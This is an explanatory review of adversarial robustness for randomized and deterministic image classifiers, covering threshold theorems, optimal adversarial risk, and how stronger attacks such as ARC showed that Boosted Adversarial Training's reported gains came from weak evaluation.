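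Three equally likely members give three ensembles. The first outputs 1 when at least one member does, the second when at least two do, and the third when all three do. The mixture's risk is the average of the three ensembles' risks. The table shows this for an input with true label 1 that every member labels correctly before the attack.

| What the attacker can do | At least one | At least two | All three | Mixture's error |
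|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fool any one member, but no two at once | Right | Right | Wrong | ⅓ |
| Fool two members at once, but not all three | Right | Wrong | Wrong | ⅔ |

For true label 0, the first and third ensembles change places. Over the whole data, at least one of the three ensembles has a risk no higher than the mixture's, but it may be a lopsided vote rather than a majority. Likewise, some weighted vote among Meunier and colleagues' ten linear classifiers does at least as well as the best mixture of them. The theorem does not cover ensembles that add up their members' scores, since the mixture's probabilities depend only on its members' labels.

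A second common kind of randomized classifier adds random noise to the input and then runs one fixed classifier. The corresponding threshold classifier outputs 1 if the probability that the fixed classifier outputs 1 on the noisy input exceeds α. With α = ½, this is randomized smoothing, a standard way to build classifiers whose robustness can be proved. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude that for any classifier with input noise, the threshold classifier is at least as robust for some α, though not necessarily ½.

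In practice, nobody can compute that probability exactly for a large network. People usually estimate it from a sample of noise, which makes the output slightly random again. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes drawing a batch of noise once and reusing it for every input, which makes the classifier deterministic. The paper proves that, with high probability over the draw, this classifier's adversarial loss is close to that of the randomized original. The batch size needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has. This guarantee is weaker than the threshold theorem's because the loss can be slightly higher, but it applies to a classifier people can run. The paper also trains classifiers on the same fixed noise they later use.

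### Families that gain nothing from mixing

A threshold classifier may lie outside the base family that the mixture's members come from. If the family contains every such threshold classifier, mixing cannot help, because for every mixture, some member of the family does as well.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a sufficient condition for deterministic classifiers to do as well as mixtures. Each classifier in a family has a set of inputs that it labels 1. If the union and the intersection of any two of these sets are each also the set for some classifier in the family, then no finite mixture of the family's classifiers has a lower adversarial risk than its deterministic classifiers can attain or approach.

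The proof rewrites a weighted vote using only "and" and "or". Suppose three members have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.6. The first and second members together exceed it, and so do the first and third, but the second and third do not. So the ensemble outputs 1 exactly when

(f₁ and f₂) or (f₁ and f₃)

output 1. Any weighted vote has this form, since an extra vote for 1 can never change the result from 1 to 0. "And" corresponds to intersection and "or" to union, so a family closed under both operations contains every such ensemble.

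The set of all measurable classifiers meets the condition. So does the family of rules on a line that output 1 to the right of some point, because the union or intersection of two such rules is one of the two. Pinot and colleagues' family, in which each classifier is the sign of a continuous function, also meets it. Taking the larger of two functions at each input gives the union, taking the smaller gives the intersection, and both results are continuous. Pinot and colleagues proved that randomization helps in this family, but it would bring no benefit if attacks carried no penalty.

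Linear classifiers in a plane do not meet the condition, because the region where two of them both output 1 is usually a wedge, and a single straight line cannot bound a wedge. Neural networks of a fixed size generally don't meet it either, since combining two networks usually requires a larger one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so even if a family doesn't meet it, mixing its classifiers may still bring no gain on particular data.

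### The best possible two-class classifier

Before the threshold theorem, Pydi and Jog reached a similar conclusion by analyzing the attacker's side of the problem. Their result also gives a formula for the lowest adversarial risk any classifier can have.

Suppose the two classes are equally common, and inputs of class 0 are paired where possible with inputs of class 1 at most 2ε away. The attacker can move both inputs in a pair to their midpoint, where the classifier can't tell them apart. If it outputs 1 there with probability q, it errs with probability q on the class 0 input and 1 − q on the class 1 input. The average is ½ for any q, so randomizing makes no difference. Every classifier's adversarial risk is therefore at least half the share of the data that can be paired this way.

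Pydi and Jog prove that deterministic classifiers can get as close as desired to this bound:

$$\inf_h R_\varepsilon(h)=\tfrac12\big(1-D_\varepsilon\big).$$

D_ε is the share of each class left unpaired when the attacker pairs as much data as possible. In the three-point example, every point of class −1 is within 2 of every point of class +1, so D_ε is 0 and the formula gives ½, the risk of the constant rule. In the previous section's example with two bell curves, the attacker can pair 13.4% of the data, so the formula gives half of that, 6.7%, which is the risk of the classifier with its boundary at 0. Pydi and Jog also give a version of the formula for classes that are not equally common.

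In ordinary Euclidean space, a deterministic classifier attains the minimum exactly. The proof uses an inequality about the "or" and "and" rules for two classifiers, f and g:

$$R_\varepsilon(f\text{ or }g)+R_\varepsilon(f\text{ and }g)\ \le\ R_\varepsilon(f)+R_\varepsilon(g).$$

By the threshold theorem, half of the left side is the risk of an even mixture of f and g, and half of the right side is the average of their individual risks. So an even mixture can have a lower risk than the average of its members, but the better of the two combined rules has a risk at least as low as the mixture's. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude that two classifiers that are both optimal among deterministic ones can be in a matching-penny configuration only on a set of inputs with probability zero, since otherwise an even mixture would beat them both.

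In more general spaces, Pydi and Jog's argument requires a halfway point between any two inputs. Under that condition, it shows that randomizing has no advantage, but it does not show that any classifier attains the minimum.

In *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021) gave a different proof that an optimal classifier exists. Existence is easy to show without an attacker, because the best classifier can treat every input separately and give each its more probable label. An attacker makes the error at one input depend on the labels of all the inputs within ε. The proof therefore takes a sequence of classifiers whose risks approach the minimum, extracts a convergent subsequence, and shows that its limit attains the minimum.

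Their theorem covers attacks measured in any norm, but it requires at least one class to have a probability density. The 2021 conference version lacked this requirement and contained an error in a definition, and the extended version corrects both.

The theorem also guarantees that there is an optimal classifier in which every input labelled 1 belongs to some ball of radius ε that is labelled 1 throughout. If a region labelled 1 is too small or thin to contain such a ball, the defender can relabel it 0 without doing worse. The region cannot protect inputs of class 1, because the attacker can push them out of it, and it gives the attacker somewhere to push inputs of class 0.

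### Why a price on attacks changes the answer

Pinot and colleagues showed that every deterministic two-class classifier does worse than some mixture. Their result depends on the penalty for attacking, so it does not contradict these theorems. A short calculation shows how the penalty interferes with the threshold argument.

Consider one input and a randomized classifier. Let a be the probability of error if the attacker leaves the input alone, and b the highest probability of error the attacker can cause by moving it. Each move costs λ. The attacker moves the input only if it pays to do so, and therefore scores

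$$\max(a,\ b-\lambda).$$

Now let the attacker face the threshold classifiers one at a time. A share a of them already mislabel the input, so the attacker scores 1 on each without moving anything. A further share b − a label it correctly but fail when the attacker moves it, which yields 1 − λ each. The rest yield nothing. The average score is

$$a+(1-\lambda)(b-a).$$

The attacker's average score against the threshold classifiers equals b − λ(b − a). This is never less than a, and it is never less than b − λ because b − a is at most 1. The average is therefore at least as high as the attacker's score against the randomized classifier. If λ is above 0, it is strictly higher unless b equals a or b − a equals 1.

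When attacks carry no penalty, both scores equal b, and the threshold theorem follows. When attacks carry a penalty, the randomized classifier's risk may be lower than the average of the threshold classifiers' risks. The best threshold classifier's risk is also at or below that average, so the argument no longer shows which classifier is better.

The difference arises because the attacker incurs the full penalty for a move that only sometimes works against the mixture. Suppose a move raises the mixture's probability of error from 0 to 0.1 and carries a penalty of 0.2. The attacker won't make it, and scores 0. Against each threshold classifier separately, the attacker makes the move only when it is certain to work. It scores 0.8 on a tenth of the classifiers and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.08. Mixing can thus deter attacks that would be worthwhile against some of the deterministic classifiers.

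For example, in the bell-curve mixture from the previous section, the threshold classifier is h₁ (boundary at 0) for thresholds below 0.9 and h₂ (boundary at 0.5) for the rest.

| | Risk, attacks free | Penalized risk, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| h₂ | 9.1% | 8.0% |
| Average over thresholds | 6.9% | 6.0% |
| Mixture | 6.9% | 5.5% |

The mixture's risk matches the average risk over thresholds when attacks carry no penalty, and is lower when they do. The two theorems are therefore consistent, and which one applies depends on whether a real attacker loses something by making an attempt that may fail. Under the standard definition of adversarial risk, the attacker loses nothing, so the threshold theorem applies.

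Randomizing can also help in a related problem called strategic classification. In this problem, people change their own data to get a better decision, for instance on a loan, which usually takes some effort or expense. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, show that the best randomized classifier is at least as accurate as the best deterministic one, and more accurate under certain conditions. The result does not carry over directly to adversarial examples, because the people in this problem want a particular label rather than an error.

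### What the deterministic classifier costs

Defenders of randomization can accept the threshold theorem and still prefer a mixture, partly because the theorem compares the mixture with classifiers that may be more complex than the ones in it. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues say that randomization becomes unnecessary if the owner can use a family of classifiers large enough to include the threshold classifiers, but they leave open how much more complex that family has to be. An owner restricted to linear classifiers, perhaps because each decision must be easy to explain, may have no deterministic classifier that matches the best mixture.

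Computation is a more common concern. A mixture runs only one network per input, while the corresponding voting ensemble has to run several, even when it can stop early because the remaining votes cannot change the result. An owner with limited computing power therefore has little reason to abandon a mixture because of the theorem.

Someone who has already trained a mixture can build its threshold classifiers from the same members without further training, so the objection that the deterministic classifier is harder to train is less convincing. If the M members are equally likely, there are only M threshold classifiers to compare. But choosing among them requires estimating each one's adversarial risk, and a weak attack could make the wrong one look best.

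The existence theorems do not show how to train the best deterministic classifier from scratch, which is a harder problem. Training methods generally minimize a smooth stand-in for the 0–1 loss. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) proves that, for two classes and under an assumption about the data distribution, minimizing a convex stand-in reliably leads to the lowest adversarial risk if and only if the optimal classifier is essentially unique. If several substantially different classifiers are optimal, even minimizing the stand-in perfectly may produce a classifier with a higher adversarial risk.

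Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, have since given an algorithm that trains a deterministic classifier with a guaranteed bound on its adversarial risk. They assume that inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions and that the attacker can move each input a straight-line distance of up to r. They compare the classifier with rules for which the probability that an input lies within distance s of the decision boundary is at most Ks, for every s. If opt is the lowest ordinary error of any such rule, the classifier's adversarial risk is at most opt plus a constant times Kr.

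The algorithm uses thresholds much as Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' proof does. It first fits a polynomial to the labels while limiting how much the polynomial varies, on average, within distance r of an input. A random threshold then turns the polynomial into a classifier with low expected error and, in expectation, few inputs near the boundary. But there may be no single threshold that does well on both measures. For their most accurate guarantee, Lange and colleagues therefore mix a small number of thresholds, then turn the mixture into a deterministic classifier by dividing the input space into regions, each with its own threshold. They choose the regions so that each threshold causes about the same share of errors and of inputs near the boundary as it would in the mixture. They credit OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol with the idea for this step.

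The guarantee is far from practical for images. The running time is d raised to a power that grows roughly as 1/r². For r = 0.1 that power is on the order of 100, and d is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. The Gaussian assumption also matters, because Lange and colleagues show that without any assumption about the data, learning classes like theirs can take exponentially many examples. They describe another method from 2026 that works for any data distribution, but it starts from a classifier that is already supposed to be robust and returns a corrected version. The distance over which the corrected classifier is robust shrinks by a factor of about √d, or about 55 for CIFAR-10.

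## The case that the measured gains came from weak attacks

Nobody knows how to train the best possible deterministic classifier for real images, so the practical alternative to a mixture is usually a single adversarially trained network. In 2020, Pinot and colleagues reported that their mixture was 13 percentage points more accurate than such a network on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Two other groups re-examined the method in 2022, and each found that the 2020 attack had missed many damaging changes to the images and that the mixture did worse than the single network under a better attack.

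### Boosted Adversarial Training

The method is Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT), which Pinot and colleagues developed from their theorem. It has four steps:

1. Train a network h₁ by adversarial training.
2. Use PGD to alter the training images so as to fool h₁, and keep their true labels.
3. Train a second network h₂ on the altered images in the ordinary way, without attacking h₂.
4. Draw between the two networks for each input. To set the probabilities, try several values and keep the one with the highest measured robust accuracy.

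In the main experiments, the mixture ran h₁ 80% of the time and h₂ 20% of the time. h₂ was trained to label images that fool h₁, but not to resist attacks on itself. The hope is that a change that fools h₁ will usually fail against h₂, while a change that fools only h₂ will succeed one time in five.

Pinot and colleagues tested the mixture with adaptive PGD and with a similarly adapted version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that causes an error. The table gives the accuracy they measured.

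| | Untouched images | Adaptive PGD, ε = 0.031 | Carlini–Wagner, ε = 0.4 | Carlini–Wagner, ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, single network | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, mixture | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-100, single network | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-100, mixture | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

The mixture lost two or three points on untouched images and gained 13 or 14 under PGD. Even if these scores are accurate, the CIFAR-10 comparison overstates the benefit of mixing because it uses two versions of h₁. The single network in the table is the version that did best on untouched images, and it scored 0.42 under attack. The mixture contains the version that did best under attack, which scored 0.46 on its own. Adding h₂ therefore raised the score by 9 points, not 13. A mixture that Pinot and colleagues built on the 0.42 version scored 0.52.

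### Why the evaluation looked sound

By 2020 it was well known that weak attacks could make a randomized defence look strong, and Pinot and colleagues took care to avoid this. They followed a list of checks that Florian Tramèr and colleagues had recommended that year:

- They computed the average over the two networks exactly, so the attack contained no sampling error.
- They ran PGD for 100 steps, five times as many as in training. Going to 200 steps made no difference.
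- They repeated the attack from three random starting points and kept the best result.
- The loss had stopped fluctuating by the end of each run.
- With a large enough budget, the attack brought the mixture's accuracy down to zero. They took this as evidence that the networks were not hiding useful gradients.

They also noticed that the two networks' raw scores for the same image could differ greatly in size, which can distort an average of scores. So for the Carlini–Wagner attack they tried both averaging the scores and averaging the losses, and kept whichever caused more errors. For PGD they averaged the scores.

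Most of these checks test how well the attack raises its loss, not whether a higher loss means more errors. With a single two-class network, it does, because the label is wrong whenever the loss is above a fixed value. With a mixture, the average loss can be high while every member is still right. The large-budget check doesn't detect this problem either. With a large enough budget, some change fools both networks at once, and even an attack that performs badly at normal budgets may find it.

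Perdomo and Singer warned in 2019 that an attack on the average of several classifiers could be arbitrarily ineffective. For linear classifiers, they proposed running PGD on a sum of losses, each of which falls to zero once its classifier is fooled. They proved that this works if some allowed change to the input fools every classifier at once. The guarantee doesn't cover matching-penny inputs, which are the only inputs on which a mixture does better than its members do on average.

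### An averaged step that fools neither member

In 2022, Dbouk and Shanbhag analyzed how adaptive PGD attacks a mixture of linear classifiers. A small example shows the problem. An input with true label 1 lies at the point (0, 0) in a plane, and the attacker may move it up to 1 in any direction. The mixture has two equally likely members. At a point (u, v), the first gives label 1 a score of 0.9 − u and the second a score of 0.9 − v. Each member outputs 1 if its score is positive. The loss is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^−score).

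| Move | First member's score | Second member's score | Average loss | Mixture's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Right, to (1, 0) | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.54 | ½ |
| Up, to (0, 1) | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.54 | ½ |
| Diagonally, to (0.71, 0.71) | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0 |

The attacker can force an error of ½ by moving the input straight right or straight up. But the average loss is highest on the diagonal, where the input is close to both boundaries but crosses neither. PGD maximizes the average loss, so it ends up there from any starting point, and the experimenter records the input as safe. More steps or restarts would not help, because PGD has already reached the maximum of the average loss. Averaging the scores instead of the losses leads to the same diagonal move.

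The general reason is visible in the gradient. Suppose member i has score wᵢ·x + bᵢ and probability qᵢ of being drawn, and the true label y is 1 or −1. The gradient of the average loss is

$$g=-y\sum_{i=1}^{M} q_i\,\lambda_i\,w_i,$$

where λᵢ is the probability that member i assigns to the wrong label. PGD would step in the same direction if it were attacking a single linear classifier with weights Σqᵢλᵢwᵢ. Dbouk and Shanbhag call this the auxiliary classifier. It changes from step to step as the λᵢ change, and it need not be a member of the mixture. In the example, its boundary runs diagonally across the plane. Fooling it gains the attacker nothing, because the owner never runs it.

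Dbouk and Shanbhag then define a minimum standard for attacks on mixtures. Suppose every member labels an input correctly, but some allowed change would fool at least one of them. A consistent attack always finds such a change, though not necessarily the one that fools the most members.

The proof that adaptive PGD is not consistent uses two classifiers on a line. One outputs 1 to the right of −1, and the other outputs 1 to the left of 1. An input with true label 1 lies at 0, and the attacker may move it by up to 2. Moving far enough in either direction fools one of the classifiers, but at 0 the two gradients are equal and opposite, so their average is zero and PGD never moves. The proof depends on PGD starting at exactly 0. The average loss rises in both directions from there, so a random start would almost always escape. The diagonal example is more worrying for an experimenter because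 no starting point avoids it.

Several ensemble methods train their members to have gradients that point in different directions, in the hope that a change that fools one member will not fool the others. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that this can raise a mixture's score under adaptive PGD without making the mixture harder to fool, because the gradients cancel.

BAT creates a similar conflict because it trains h₂ to correctly classify the images that fool h₁. The direction that raises h₁'s loss may therefore barely raise h₂'s loss, or may lower it. Dbouk and Shanbhag attribute the mixture's misleading scores to h₂'s resistance to attacks on h₁.

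### An attack that takes the members one at a time

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed a replacement called ARC, short for Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers. It deals with one member at a time and checks its progress by counting errors, so it does not rely on an average loss. For linear members it works like this:

1. Order the members from the most to the least probable, and start with no change to the input.
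2. For the next member, calculate the direction and distance of the nearest point on its boundary.
3. Add a push in that direction to the current change, and rescale the result to length ε. If the boundary is within the budget, make the push strong enough that the rescaled change is certain to fool this member.
4. Calculate the mixture's expected accuracy on the altered input. Keep the new change if the accuracy has not risen, and otherwise go back to the previous one.
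5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every member has had its turn.

In the diagonal example, ARC first moves the input right to (1, 0). This fools the first member and lowers the expected accuracy from 1 to ½. To fool the second member as well, ARC adds a strong upward push. After rescaling, the input lands at about (0.11, 0.99), where the second member is wrong but the first is right again. The accuracy is still ½, so ARC keeps the change. It finishes with an error of ½, the most any attacker can force here.

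Neural networks have curved boundaries, so ARC approximates each network by a linear function near the current image. It estimates the nearest boundary with any other class, takes a limited step, and repeats from the new image. Dbouk and Shanbhag used 20 rounds on the CIFAR images. Checking every class is slow when there are many, so on CIFAR-100 they considered only the four classes with the highest scores after the network's current label. This cut the time to test a mixture from 50 minutes to under 4 and changed measured accuracy by at most 0.13 points.

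ARC is provably consistent when the members are linear and there are two classes. If some allowed change fools a member, that member's boundary must lie within the budget. By the time ARC has processed that member, it has either already fooled another one or produced a change that is certain to fool this one. Either way, expected accuracy is then below 1, and it stays there because ARC never accepts a change that raises it.

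The theorem does not show that ARC finds the most damaging change. Suppose three members have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the attacker can fool either the first alone or the other two together. The best attack fools the second and third, for an error of 0.6. ARC starts with the first member and reaches an error of 0.4. It then tries a change aimed at the second member alone. If that change misses the third, the error would drop to 0.3, so ARC rejects it. If the same happens when it aims at the third member, ARC stops at 0.4.

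Any fast attack will have some weakness of this kind unless P equals NP, since finding the best change for a mixture is NP-hard. Meunier and colleagues show why by swapping the roles of the classifiers and the input. If we treat each member's weights as a data point, the attacker's change acts as a linear classifier on those points. Finding the change that fools the most members then means finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors, which is known to be hard.

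The problem is easier when the mixture has a fixed number of linear members. Perdomo and Singer observe that M classifiers with K possible labels divide the input space into at most K^M regions, and that the mixture's error is constant within each region. If the members are linear, the regions are convex, so an attacker can check them one by one. With two members and two classes, there are at most four. The regions of neural networks are not convex, so no comparable exact method exists even for a mixture as small as BAT's.

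There is no proof that ARC is consistent for neural networks, let alone optimal. In *Lattice Climber Attack*, Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025) proposed two properties that an attack on mixtures should have, effectiveness and maximality, and showed that existing attacks did not have both. A mixture's accuracy under ARC is therefore only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, though usually a much lower one than adaptive PGD gives.

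### BAT mixtures under ARC

Dbouk and Shanbhag trained their own BAT mixtures and used each mixture's first network as the single-network baseline. They searched for the best probabilities using adaptive PGD, as Pinot and colleagues had done, and found that the best probability for h₁ was about 0.9. They then used ARC to attack the same mixtures, keeping the probabilities unchanged.

On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a single ResNet-20, a small network, had a robust accuracy of 45.66%. The mixture scored 61.10% under adaptive PGD, about 15 points higher, but only 40.71% under ARC, about 5 points lower. Across this and four other network designs on CIFAR-10, the mixtures were 9 to 15 points ahead of the single network under adaptive PGD and 3 to 6 points behind it under ARC.

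They also found the same pattern on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a thousand classes. All the figures below are percentages for ℓ∞ attacks.

| Image set | Budget | Single network, PGD | Single network, ARC | Mixture, adaptive PGD | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 53.55 | 49.01 | 65.99 | 52.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 45.66 | 42.36 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
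| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 22.29 | 18.36 | 33.37 | 17.45 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 24.33 | 21.03 | 35.92 | 19.54 |

Dbouk and Shanbhag's main comparison uses PGD to attack the single network and ARC to attack the mixture. This exaggerates the mixture's disadvantage, because ARC is also somewhat stronger than PGD against a single network. When ARC attacks both, the mixture trails by less than 2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.5 on ImageNet, rather than by 5 on each, but it still shows none of the gains suggested by adaptive PGD.

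On SVHN, the mixture scores 3 points higher than the single network when ARC attacks both, but this can't be a real advantage. ARC fooled h₂ on every SVHN image when attacking it alone, so the mixture's true accuracy is at most 50% (the next section gives the arithmetic). ARC must have missed some damaging changes when attacking the mixture, which confirms that it is not optimal for neural networks.

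The results with ℓ2 attacks were similar. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-20 mixture scored 69.21% under adaptive PGD and 55.44% under ARC, while the single network scored 62.43% under PGD. On ImageNet, the mixture scored 49.62% under adaptive PGD and 42.09% under ARC, while the single network scored 47.61% under PGD.

### Checking that ARC was not just a longer search

Adaptive PGD might have done badly only because it had not searched for long enough. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested this on the ResNet-20 mixture for CIFAR-10 by giving the attack random starting points and then ten restarts.

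| Attack | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive PGD | 61.10% | 69.21% |
| With a random start | 62.80% | 69.28% |
| With ten random restarts | 62.95% | 70.14% |
| ARC | 40.71% | 55.44% |

The extra effort made the attack slightly weaker. With restarts, the attacker keeps the change with the highest average loss, which may not be the one that causes the most errors. In the diagonal example, if one restart stopped partway and fooled one member, and another reached the diagonal and fooled neither, the attacker would keep the second. The result fits Dbouk and Shanbhag's explanation well, since more restarts would have improved a search that was merely too short.

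ARC was also the stronger attack across all the step counts, budgets and probabilities of running h₁ that were tested. For the ResNet-20 mixtures on CIFAR-10, accuracy under ARC was always highest when h₁ ran every time, which means not mixing at all. A mixture had scored higher under adaptive PGD only because that attack underestimated the damage an attacker could do to it.

Pinot and colleagues expected their theorem to guarantee that a BAT mixture would do at least as well as its first network. The sweep shows that this guarantee does not extend to BAT as people would use it. This does not contradict the theorem, because the experiments do not meet its assumptions.

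ARC also did more damage than every other variant of the older attacks that Dbouk and Shanbhag tried. These included averaging scores instead of losses, adapting the Carlini–Wagner attack in the same two ways, and attacking one network picked at random. When the probability of h₁ was between 0.5 and 0.9, ARC beat all of them by about 20 points.

One of their simplest variants attacked h₁ and ignored h₂. When h₁ had a probability of 0.8 or more, this variant was more effective than every adapted version of PGD and Carlini–Wagner. An attack that accounts for both classifiers should never do worse than one that ignores h₂, so comparing the two would have revealed the problem without any new method.

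Adaptive PGD also fails on inputs other than matching-penny ones. Dbouk and Shanbhag show three ImageNet photographs for which ARC found a change that fools both networks, while adaptive PGD with the same budget fooled neither. Randomizing between the networks gave no protection on those images, but an evaluation using adaptive PGD would still have counted them in the mixture's favour.

### Averaging probabilities instead of scores

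Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, broke BAT independently and kept much closer to the original attack. They still used PGD, but changed what it averaged. Pinot and colleagues' attack added up the two networks' raw scores, weighted by how often each network runs, and then calculated the loss from the total. Zhang and colleagues first converted each network's scores into probabilities for the classes. Their attack maximizes

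$$-\log\sum_{i=1}^{M} q_i\,p_i(y\mid x'),$$

where pᵢ(y | x′) is the probability that network i gives to the correct label on the altered image.

Averaging the members' probabilities fits the attacker's goal better than averaging their raw scores. The attacker wants to lower the mixture's accuracy, which depends only on which members are right and how often each one runs. Raw scores have no upper limit, so one network's very high score for the correct label can hide another's error in the average. A probability cannot exceed 1, so confidence beyond a certain point makes little difference.

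The diagonal example shows when this matters. Multiplying both members' scores by ten makes the members more confident but doesn't change any of their labels.

| Move | Average score | Average probability of the correct label | Mixture's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, to (1, 0) | 4.0 | 0.63 | ½ |
| Diagonally, to (0.71, 0.71) | 1.9 | 0.87 | 0 |

An attacker who minimizes the average score still chooses the diagonal and fools neither member, while one who minimizes the average probability moves right or up and fools one. But with the original, smaller scores, the average probability is 0.59 after moving right and 0.55 on the diagonal, so the second attacker also chooses the diagonal and fools neither. Averaging probabilities works better when the members are confident, but it is not consistent in Dbouk and Shanbhag's sense.

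Zhang and colleagues tested a BAT mixture of two nine-layer networks on CIFAR-10.

| Attack on the mixture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.08% |
| Changes designed to fool h₁ only | 54.60% |
| PGD on averaged scores | 60.72% |
| PGD on averaged probabilities | 37.37% |

A single adversarially trained network of the same design scored 80.29% on untouched images and 45.08% under PGD. The mixture had seemed about 16 points better than that PGD score, but under the new attack it was about 8 points worse. Attacking h₁ alone again reduced accuracy more than the supposedly adaptive attack did.

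The two groups used different networks and different attacks, so a mistake in one group's code is unlikely to explain the result. Breaking BAT also doesn't require an elaborate method such as ARC, since Zhang and colleagues did it by changing one line of the loss function.

Pinot and colleagues had acknowledged that BAT came with no certified accuracy and that better attacks had always turned up in the past. They called for defences whose robustness could be proved. Dbouk and Shanbhag made the same recommendation, but still considered mixtures worth pursuing because a mixture takes no more compute to run than a single network.

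### Mixtures of other networks

BAT's second network is not robust on its own, so BAT's failure might be only weak evidence against mixtures with more evenly matched members. Dbouk and Shanbhag therefore tested networks trained with DVERGE, a 2020 method that trains several networks together to be vulnerable to different changes. Its designers did not intend it specifically for mixtures, but anyone can make a mixture from the networks they released.

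Dbouk and Shanbhag took three DVERGE networks for CIFAR-10 and ran each with probability ⅓. The networks looked well suited to a mixture because each labelled about 87% of images correctly when the attack targeted one of the others, though almost none when the attack targeted it directly. The mixture scored 43.36% under adaptive PGD with a budget of 8/255, close to the 45.66% of a single adversarially trained network, but only 14.88% under ARC.

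An accuracy of 14.88% is too low for most of the images to have been in a matching-penny configuration. If at least one of the three networks is right about an altered image, the mixture's accuracy on that image is at least ⅓. ARC must therefore have fooled all three networks at once on at least 55% of the images. The networks had resisted attacks on one another because those attacks were not designed to fool all three.

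Dbouk and Shanbhag repeated the test with ADP and TRS, two other methods for training diverse ensembles. ARC did more damage than adaptive PGD in both cases, and by a wide margin for TRS. TRS encourages the networks' gradients to differ, so one would expect averaging them to work badly.

The results were different when every member was robust. Dbouk and Shanbhag adversarially trained up to eight ResNet-20 networks separately, changing only the random starting weights, and ran each equally often. Each network alone had a robust accuracy of about 62% against ℓ2 attacks. The gap between adaptive PGD and ARC was fairly small for these mixtures, and accuracy rose with the number of members under both attacks. The improvement with eight networks was less than 3 percentage points. They recommended comparing any new way to train mixtures with this simple baseline.

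Weak attacks have continued to inflate the scores of newer ensembles. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) re-tested a classifier that combines the predictions that several of its own layers make on randomly altered copies of an image. Its robust accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

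## When mixing a given set of classifiers lowers the risk

The threshold theorem compares a mixture with voting ensembles, which may have to run every member. Someone who has several trained networks but can run only one per input can either always run the best network or draw one at random. In 2023, both Gnecco Heredia and colleagues and Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out when drawing at random gives the lower adversarial risk. Their results apply to any number of classes and any kind of classifier, including neural networks.

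### The matching-penny gap

A mixture does better than its members' average only on inputs where no single change fools every vulnerable member. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues measure this with the matching-penny gap. To compute it for a given input, they take the total probability of picking a member that the attacker can fool, allowing a different change for each member. They then subtract the highest probability of picking a fooled member that the attacker can achieve with a single change.

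Suppose a mixture has three members with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the attacker can fool each one individually. The members that can be fooled then have a total probability of 1. One change to the input fools the second and third members together, but no change fools the first along with another. The attacker's best single change therefore fools members with a total probability of 0.6, and the gap between the two totals is 0.4.

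The second total is the mixture's error on that input. The first total, averaged over all inputs, is the average of the members' risks, because each member contributes its probability on exactly those inputs where the attacker can fool it. This gives an identity:

$$R_\varepsilon(q)=\sum_i q_i\,R_\varepsilon(h_i)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\pi_q(x,y)\big],$$

where π_q(x, y) is the gap at one input. The average of the members' risks is also the risk against an attacker who sees which member the mixture has drawn. The expected gap is therefore the amount the owner gains by keeping the draw hidden.

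A mixture beats its best member exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\pi_q(x,y)\big]\;>\;\sum_i q_i\,R_\varepsilon(h_i)-\min_i R_\varepsilon(h_i).$$

The right side is the added risk from sometimes running a member that isn't the best. If the expected gap is zero, mixing can't help. If two members tie for the lowest risk and the gap between them is positive on some share of the data, every mixture of the two has lower risk than either. Replacing the minimum with the lowest risk in the whole base family gives the condition for beating every classifier in that family.

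### The largest and smallest possible gains

In an example from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, mixing reduces the risk from 1 to 0. All the data sit at one point with true label 1, and the attacker can move it anywhere within a circle of radius ε centred there. The base classifiers are the linear classifiers whose boundaries just touch this circle. Each outputs 1 on the side of its boundary containing the centre, and 0 on the boundary and beyond.

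The attacker can fool any one of these classifiers by moving the input to the point where that classifier's boundary touches the circle, so each has a risk of 1. But that point is on the correct side of every other boundary, so an even mixture of M of the classifiers has a risk of 1/M. If the owner draws the boundary's direction uniformly from the full circle, the attacker has no chance of guessing it exactly, and the risk is 0.

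The risk drops to exactly 0 only because the boundaries touch the circle without crossing it. If they passed at a distance of 0.9ε from the centre instead, moving the input to any point on the edge of the circle would fool every classifier whose direction was within about 26 degrees of the direction of the move. Those are about 14% of the classifiers, so the mixture's risk would be about 0.14. A rule that always outputs 1 has zero risk in either case, but it isn't in the family.

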